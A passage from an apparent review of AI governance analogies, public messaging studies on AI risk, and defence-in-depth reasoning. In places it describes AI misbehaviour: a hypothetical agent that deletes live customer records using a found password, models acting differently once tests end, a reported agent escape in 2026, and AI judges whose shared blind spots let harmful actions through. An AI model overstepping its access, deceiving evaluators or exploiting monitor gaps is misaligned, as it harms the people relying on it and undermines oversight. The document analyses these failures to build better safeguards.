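Besides having redundant equipment, nuclear plants need a licence, which a regulator can refuse. Japan Today reports that shortly before Robinson's essay became news, AI executives met at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. Companies that kept those promises would have safeguards like a nuclear plant's, but no regulator. Some of the studies in Hatz's review go further, recommending that developers prove certain risks are below a set limit before they proceed, that operators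 be liable for accidents, and that companies decide in advance which incidents they must report.

Hatz finds this research fairly optimistic. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also consider governing AI at home more urgent than international frameworks. But engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. Robinson also shares MIRI's worry that models may behave differently once a test is over, whereas an inspector's presence does not make a reactor run more safely.

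### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could win a nuclear war, because the other could still retaliate. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, the others would sabotage the project. They might covertly corrupt its training, attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Because each state would expect sabotage, none would try to build such a system.

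*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the aim is to make those threats stable. The original proposal includes agreed steps of escalation, data centres built far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them.

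The nuclear version has an advantage that MAIM lacks. A state whose missiles can survive a first strike can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, a state that waits for certainty may find that its rival has already finished. It therefore has to act on signs of progress, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt those signs:

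- Chips and data centres are incomplete measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites are doing the work.
- Spying on a rival's progress can look like stealing its methods, and can itself raise tensions.

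Some invented numbers show how serious false alarms could be. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Intelligence services would detect a real project 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

About 85% of alarms would be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. Fear of being attacked by mistake gives each side a reason to strike first.

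Plans to stop AI projects by force also assume that interfering at some detectable level of progress would prevent superintelligence, a point MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes about an earlier proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that MAIM could prevent a race, but argues that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument answers some of this criticism, because states that would threaten sabotage anyway would face false alarms with or without MAIM. It still leaves open whether the stabilising measures would reduce false alarms enough.

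### A mathematical model of a race

An "arms race" can also mean something more exact than a comparison with the Cold War. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

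score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, while when µ is small, a team can easily win by cutting precautions.

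The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose both choose complete safety and one considers cutting its safety level, s, by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now have a 1% chance of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same amount. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both stay completely safe and the risk is zero.

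If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/2. A weak team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win otherwise. The stronger team still wins, and the average risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the size of the lead determines the risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by choosing anything below 0.2. It would do so, because it would prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4, because the other team would then need a level below zero to win. That leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

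The formulas give these risks for other cases with µ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, teams take the least risk when they know nothing about capabilities, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and merging projects, but they are more cautious about secrecy because it can undermine that trust.

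The result about information creates a problem for MAIM, which requires rivals to watch each other's progress. But the model covers only information about capability. It leaves out the possibility that companies able to check each other's precautions might agree on a minimum level of safety. It also assumes a single race with one winner and one possible disaster at the end, so nobody can learn from a smaller accident first. A later model described by Hatz combines an arms race with a race for patents. In that model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and safety research can increase risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner.

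### When talk of a race helps to start one

Enmity (e) in this model measures how bad each team believes a rival's success would be, so speeches can change it even if the technology stays the same. If officials persuade two teams that losing would be as bad as a disaster, e might rise from 0.5 to 1. When each team knows only its own capability, this raises the risk of disaster from 19% to 33%.

Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that the US Department of Energy posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". A Chinese official could reasonably take this as a reason to speed up, and an American official could then cite the Chinese response as proof of a race. This is most likely when each side is unsure what the other intends and treats public statements as evidence. Calling AI development a race matters less if companies are already competing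 hard for customers, and avoiding the word would not slow a rival that was determined to win.

Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon. They do see a danger of arms races in its military uses. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

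### AI models as company insiders

A more modest comparison is between an AI model and a company insider, such as an employee with wide access to the company's systems. Either might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

Firewalls do little to stop insiders, who already have legitimate access. Companies instead limit what each employee can reach, keep logs and require a second person's approval for dangerous actions. Requiring approval for large deletions could have saved the forty thousand records in the hypothetical case of the database agent.

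People can compare AI to human insiders whether they see it as a tool or as an agent with its own goals, since careless and disloyal insiders call for many of the same precautions. The comparison is weaker where the precautions depend on human limits. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, and they work slowly enough for a supervisor to step in. A thousand copies of one model might also make the same mistake at once, which is unlikely with a thousand employees.

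### How to test an analogy

The Institute for Law & AI's review suggests questions to ask about any analogy, rather than recommending a search for the one correct analogy. The questions are which features of AI the analogy emphasises, whether it describes them well, what it hides, which other analogies would fit the same features, and what each would mean for regulation. The last question includes which existing agencies would regulate AI and which groups could work together to support a law.

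An "IAEA for AI" would need to find and measure what it regulates, as inspectors do with nuclear material. This is partly possible for chips but hardly possible for software. The comparison also obscures the leading role of private companies in AI, since governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Comparing AI companies to banks or airlines would reflect that role, and would suggest using national regulators rather than an international agency.

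Why someone chose a particular analogy also matters. Tooze (2026) observes in *Against historic normalization* that popular historical analogies tend to end reassuringly. The world survived the nuclear arms race, so comparing AI to it can suggest that people will manage AI too. But nobody can rerun the Cold War to find out how much of its outcome was luck.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three analogies. The nuclear comparison supports outside audits and export controls, the Industrial Revolution supports retraining and wage insurance, and the history of computing suggests that a few companies will dominate and privacy will decline. Each analogy covers problems that the others miss, but together they provide no way to decide which problem should take priority.

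Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where nuclear policies would fail for AI. Ideas such as deterrence help researchers describe how the two situations differ, and the Baruch Plan shows that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology. Failed comparisons can also lead to better proposals. When researchers saw that inspectors could not monitor software as they monitor uranium, many turned to chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. This defence applies only when people look for where a comparison fails, so it does not cover officials who call for a new Manhattan Project because the first one succeeded.

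## How framing changes opinion and policy

Frames and metaphors matter for policy only if they change what people believe or do. Researchers can measure this among the public by randomly assigning people to read different messages, but evidence about legislators comes mostly from documents. Studies of AI messages measure different outcomes, including concern about a risk, willingness to act on it and trust in the technology. A message that raises one of these may leave the others unchanged.

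### An American test of 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. A message that people picked equally often as most and least compelling scored about zero.

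Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, while people more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was second-last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

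This method ranks messages against each other, but it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade, because no comparison group answered without reading the messages. One of the 18 would rank first even if none of them would get a single person to sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, which lowered its score.

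Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why existential risk scored poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they took these ideas from studies of other topics and have not tested them on AI. The first explanation is also hard to reconcile with the middling score for weapons of mass destruction, which remind people of death too. People may find it easier to take a catastrophe seriously when they can picture its cause.

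### A British trial of 11 arguments

In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to compare 11 arguments about the harms of AI. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, an essay by a technology founder, gives four of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act.

| Harm | Score |
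|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted. The lab also found that over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but we can't tell from that total which arguments persuaded them. If each participant read a single argument, about 315 people read each one. With a signing rate of 25%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven percentage points between two groups. A large gap between the top and bottom of such a ranking is more trustworthy than the order of arguments ranked next to each other.

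In its short account of the trial, *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026), the lab adds that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is a correlation, so an argument may have led people to act by making them angry, or people already inclined to act may have been angrier to begin with.

In the trial, reading about AI in warfare also raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This fits the American result for weapons and suggests that campaigners might raise more concern about extinction by describing how it could happen than by only warning of the risk.

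Extinction ranked last in both studies, but the strongest themes differed. The American test had no environmental theme, and the British trial had no separate argument about children, so each lacked one of the other's strongest themes. Jobs ranked first in the American test but well below the environment in the British trial. The difference could come from the country, the wording or the outcome measured. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the threat with political action. A message about jobs could therefore be judged the most compelling and still lead few people to write to legislators.

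The organisations behind these studies also want to mobilise people. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent donor. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration makes it harder for a funder's hopes to influence the analysis, but independent replication would still be valuable.

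According to the founder's essay, the same pattern appears in real protests. In February 2026, about 300 people attended the largest protest yet held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. However, signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the residents were also trying to stop a specific planning decision.

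Both studies took place before AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026. If people ignored loss of control because nothing like it had happened, those incidents may have changed the ranking.

### "Least mobilising" and "distracting" are different findings

Some critics object instead that existential-risk language distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but, as *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* reports, did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

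An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true together with the Social Change Lab's result.

| Participants read | Worried about catastrophe | Worried about biased algorithms | Signed a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| A message about extinction | 50% | 60% | 11% |
| A message about data centres | 40% | 60% | 18% |

The extinction message adds one point to the last column and the data centre message adds eight, so the extinction message is less mobilising. It would be distracting only if it lowered the figure for biased algorithms. A campaigner choosing a slogan needs to know which message is more mobilising, while someone who fears that talk of extinction crowds out other problems needs to know whether it lowers the figures for those problems.

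Hoes and Gilardi measured concern in individuals, who can worry about two things at once. But newspapers have limited space, parliaments limited time and foundations limited money, so existential risk could still displace other subjects in these institutions even if no individual became less worried about those subjects. Checking this would require data on coverage, debates and grants over several years.

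### The usual size of message effects

Raising concern about AI risks seems fairly easy. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before and after reading a story about these risks, and concern rose after every story. Some of the increase might have come from people being asked twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. AI experts may be harder to persuade, since the short texts in Field's survey made no clear difference to their views.

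The effects of messaging have been measured better for climate change. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* compared ten messaging strategies with a common control group among 13,544 Americans. Most messages shifted attitudes, support for policies and intentions to act by about one to four percentage points, with similar effects on supporters of both parties. None reliably increased donations of real money. If messages about AI work the same way, most will shift opinion by only a few percentage points, and people's stated intentions will be a poor guide to their actions.

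Wording may still need to vary with the audience. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) compared American liberals and conservatives. Both responded well to the argument that AI is dehumanising, liberals slightly more so. Conservatives worried more about China getting chips and using them against the United States, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained. Officials often use this fear to argue for building AI faster, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Fear of China can therefore lead to a race or to a treaty, depending on which remedy people hear about. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, so for now campaigners can still reach both sides.

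### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." between May 2023 and August 2024 (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They identified 20 common metaphors by grouping similar answers with software and refining the groups by hand. The most frequent were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. About 1% of people compared AI to a god, and only 57 people compared it to a thief.

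The researchers also scored each answer for warmth, competence and human-likeness. To judge human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like, for example, because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People increasingly described AI as an assistant, a teacher or a friend, and less often as a computer or a search engine.

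Cheng and colleagues then examined how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together explained 12% of the variation. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the three scores another 6%. The figures for willingness to adopt AI were slightly lower. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

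In debates about catastrophic risk, people who see AI as an agent are usually the ones who worry. Among the public, however, human-like metaphors were associated with slightly more trust, probably because most people pictured a helpful assistant. Someone who hears that AI is "more like a person than a tool" might therefore worry less.

The study cannot show that metaphors cause trust. A person who finds a chatbot helpful may, for that reason, both trust it and call it a friend. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so choosing one may have influenced their answers.

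### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can separate cause from effect by giving people a metaphor instead of asking for one. In the best-known example, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city and propose a solution. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose policing and punishment, by a little under 20 percentage points in the first experiment, published in 2011, while readers of the virus version more often proposed social reforms.

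Cheng and colleagues cite this research as evidence that metaphors can change people's views without their noticing. But in 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers published four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the report without a metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about the listed policies had changed since their first studies, so the old answer options no longer separated enforcement from reform cleanly. They updated the measures and found an effect again. Both results could be right if the effect is small and depends on the details of the question.

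Reviews of the wider research also point to small effects. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined earlier experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found an average correlation of about 0.07 between using a metaphor and persuading the reader. This accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in attitudes. If half of all readers agreed overall, it would correspond to about 53.5% agreeing after the metaphorical version and 46.5% after the literal one.

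A gap of seven points can decide a close referendum, but it is far too small to explain why one participant in the 2023 forecasting project put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%. These experiments also changed only a word or two in a text that people read once. Nobody has measured the effect of much greater exposure, such as thinking of AI as a new species for ten years.

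### Three narratives about AI policy

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared manifesto-style texts from three groups of writers on AI. They asked what future each group hoped for, what it thought was wrong with society now, how it saw science and technology, and how much control it thought people had. In outline, the groups' narratives favour the following policies.

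| Narrative | Main problem | Policies it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Future systems that people cannot control | Limits on the most capable systems, safety research, international oversight |
| Acceleration | Rules and fears that delay the benefits | Few restrictions, rapid building |
| Critical scholarship | Harm to people now, rooted in inequality | Accountability, protection of rights, limits on particular uses |

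Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each narrative can narrow the policies officials consider, and they favor a pragmatic approach over any account that treats the future as already decided. Their comparison identifies which policies fit each narrative, but manifestos cannot show whether reading one changed an official's decision.

### Did existential-risk language shape laws and appointments?

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like" AI. Two months later the British government appointed him to lead its new AI taskforce. His warning may have influenced the appointment, but ministers may instead have wanted someone who knew the industry well, and Hogarth had invested in many AI companies.

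The evidence is stronger for SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People who held the existential-risk view therefore helped bring the bill about. This does not show that their language persuaded the legislators who voted for it. A legislator could have supported the bill out of concern about cyberattacks or distrust of large companies. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

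In Britain, three staff at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*. The frame that did worst with the British public apparently worked well in private meetings with politicians. The parliamentarians' support has not yet produced a law, and the government's AI bill has stalled.

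A frame and a law can also share a cause. The release of ChatGPT made warnings about extinction more prominent, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after it. They might have added those rules even without the warnings. To separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the release, a researcher could look for wording that moved from a campaigner's proposal into a draft law, ask officials which options they had already considered, or compare governments that faced the same technology but heard different arguments.

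Public pressure is unlikely to explain the early laws. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero, relative to later peaks, until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. By then the EU had adopted the AI Act and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. Search data are a rough measure of interest, but they suggest that specialists, officials and lobbyists settled those laws while most people paid little attention.

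Public attention may matter more for whether such laws survive. The founder's essay cites a study of almost 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The essay argues that this holds mainly for issues few people notice. It points to Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of the teenager Molly Russell. The act has survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, which the essay attributes to support for child safety in every party.

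Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will similarly lead to protection against catastrophic ones. Anger about chatbots and suicide could produce mandatory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They acknowledge that it might instead produce age limits and parental controls, which would do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, on catastrophic risk. Concern about one kind of harm evidently did not stop the legislature from acting on the other, but that does not show that either law led to the other.

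### Whom existential-risk language serves

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the effects of automated decisions, argues that talk of existential risk serves the companies that build AI. Critics who share this view say that warnings about a future superintelligence make present products sound more powerful than they are, and draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, for which companies are already responsible. They add that the warnings present the companies' own experts as the people governments must consult, which can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

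People who hold the concern reply that the policies they want would hurt those companies most. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which the leading companies say they aim to build. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. According to the founder's essay, a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz is fighting AI regulation. Some prominent believers also gave up industry jobs, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

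Anthropic is harder for both sides to explain because it warns of catastrophic risk while selling some of the most capable models. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that counters the industry-aligned fund. It might issue the warnings and fund the group because its leaders believe the risk is real, because rules it already follows would burden its competitors more, or both. Its motives would not show whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from making true claims.

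Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weaken the claim that language about catastrophic risk distracts the public, but they did not test its effect on regulators or on the reputation of AI products. Those effects probably depend on which rule is proposed. An expensive licence for every developer would protect large companies from new competitors, while a rule covering only developers that use very large amounts of computing power would restrict the large companies themselves.

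## Layers of defence: the Swiss cheese and bow-tie models

AI companies usually combine several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, a strategy called defence in depth. Two diagrams from safety work in other industries, the Swiss cheese model and the bow-tie, show why extra layers help. Neither clearly shows what happens when one cause defeats several layers at once, which can raise the risk a hundredfold.

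### Slices and holes

The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents in complex workplaces such as hospitals and power stations. In the version in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), each safeguard is a slice of cheese. The safeguards include equipment (such as alarms and automatic shutdowns), people (such as pilots and surgeons) and procedures. Every slice has holes, representing weaknesses, that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the danger. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

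Reason gives two sources of holes. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke plant rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, managers and procedure writers, and they may lie dormant for years. Some create lasting holes, such as an alarm nobody trusts, and others, such as time pressure, make mistakes more likely. In the invented case of the deleted records, an engineer committed an active failure by leaving the password in a readable file, and the rushed release was a latent condition.

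Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one but which keep coming until someone drains the swamp. Managers can't easily foresee which slip an engineer will make, but they can notice an unrealistic deadline before anything goes wrong.

People who use the diagram do not always agree on what it means. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 people, most of them in health care quality, who said they knew the model well. Their answers matched Perneger's reading of it about two thirds of the time, compared with half expected from guessing. Only 31% recognised that an active failure is one of the holes. 89% said that plugging a hole would make the system safer, but only 32% said the same of adding a slice. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger decided which answers were correct, but the results suggest that people can approve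 of the same picture and still understand it differently.

### A bow-tie for the deleted records

The Swiss cheese model follows one danger through a series of safeguards. A bow-tie diagram puts a single event at the knot, with its many possible causes on the left and its many possible consequences on the right. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, part of Dan Hendrycks's textbook, the AI Safety Book, explains that barriers on the left make an accident less likely and those on the right make it less severe.

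For the deleted records, the diagram might look like this, reading from left to right as the table goes down.

| Part of the bow-tie | What happens | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training has rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any route | Training that penalises actions outside the task |
| Cause | The agent finds a password for the live database | Passwords kept off test machines |
| Cause | An employee gives the agent a vague instruction | A second person checks instructions before a test |
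| **Event** | **The agent deletes live customer records** | |
| Consequence | The agent goes on to delete the whole database | An automatic stop after a hundred deletions |
| Consequence | The company loses the records for good | Backups on a separate server |
| Consequence | Customers miss payments or appointments | A plan for warning customers quickly |

The diagram helps the company notice a side with few barriers. If it had spent its whole budget on the left side, one unexpected cause could lead to a permanent loss. But the diagram can also give false comfort. Keeping passwords off test machines and keeping separate backups look like two barriers on opposite sides of the bow-tie, but if the password for the live database also opens the backup server, one leaked password would defeat both.

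### The arithmetic of four layers

Suppose that each of four safeguards misses 10% of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the share that gets past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This is 1 case in 10,000. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all four safeguards in 1% of cases. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a power cut that silences every alarm in a building is a simple example. If each safeguard still misses 10% of cases overall, it must miss slightly fewer than 10% of the cases that the shared cause does not affect. Calling that lower rate q,

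0.01 + 0.99q = 0.1, so q = 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 0.091

The safeguards still fail independently in the other 99% of cases, so the share that gets through is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁴ ≈ 0.01 + 0.00007 ≈ 0.0101

About 1% of cases now get through, a hundred times as many as before. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this, because each would still miss 10%.

The multiplication rule still works with conditional probabilities, as it does for Carlsmith's premises. The first safeguard misses 10% of cases. The second misses 18% of the cases that get past the first, the third misses 59% of those that get past both, and the fourth misses 94% of those that reach it. The last figure is so high because, in most of the cases that reach the fourth safeguard, the shared cause makes every safeguard fail.

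This changes which improvements are worth making. Halving q for all four safeguards, or adding a fifth with the same weakness, would leave the total at about 1%. Adding a fifth safeguard unaffected by the shared cause would cut the total to about 0.1%, even if it also missed 10% of cases.

### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same idea to humanity as a whole. Their first layer is prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting. The second is response, which keeps it from becoming global, and the third is resilience, which allows enough people to survive and rebuild. The probability that a particular risk leads to extinction is then

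p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Both g and e are conditional on the previous layer having failed.

With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, the risk is 1%. Cutting c by ten percentage points, to 10%, would halve the risk to 0.5%, while cutting g by ten points, to 40%, would reduce it only to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability would be easiest to halve. Because cheap improvements to any one layer eventually run out, a large budget should usually cover all three, unless one layer has almost no chance of working. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food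 supplies.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that learns much faster than anyone foresaw and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Prevention fails because the danger is new, and response fails because a single improvement gives the system so much power. Resilience is weaker than it would be against an asteroid, because a system trying to reach everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans. If that made e close to 100%, the paper's reasoning would favour spending on the two earlier layers.

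The paper does not model how the layers affect one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. The paper does discuss "risk factors" that weaken several defences at once, such as a regional war that makes international cooperation harder. The deadliest accident in aviation history is a smaller example. A terrorist attack at one airport sent extra planes to another, where congestion forced aircraft to taxi and take off along the same route, and two collided on the runway.

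### What AI companies' layers are worth

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that developers were adopting defence in depth, with safeguards during training, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and what the model produces, and monitor how people use it. The 2026 edition of the report illustrates defence in depth with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

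These descriptions rarely include figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

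| Safeguards | Missed separately | Expected to miss together if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would let through the same share:

n = ln(share missed together) / ln(average miss rate)

The average is a geometric mean. The two AI judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge count as about two. By the same formula, the four safeguards in the shared-cause example count as only two.

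A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang could not tell how much of the overlap in misses came from hard cases and how much from weaknesses the models share.

Having different layers is not enough either. On a set of cases they had not been written for, the rules missed 53%. The close match between 1.3% and 1.4% rests on seven missed actions, and Yang's statistical tests detected no dependence between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent.

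*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar AI models write, defend and test software, a flaw that one overlooks is likely to escape the others. The paper cites research showing that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing AI judges with better ones could therefore lower each one's miss rate while making the judges less independent.

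### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai ask the same question about the techniques researchers use to make AI systems safe in the first place. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. To judge where real techniques fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

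| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system rates the answers using principles that people wrote | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which learns to outperform it | 6 |
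| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weak AI systems and uses the results to train stronger ones | 2 |

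In total, they marked 27 of the 49 combinations as failures. The failure modes differ in how many techniques they affect.

| Failure mode | Techniques affected |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | 2, and 1 unclear |
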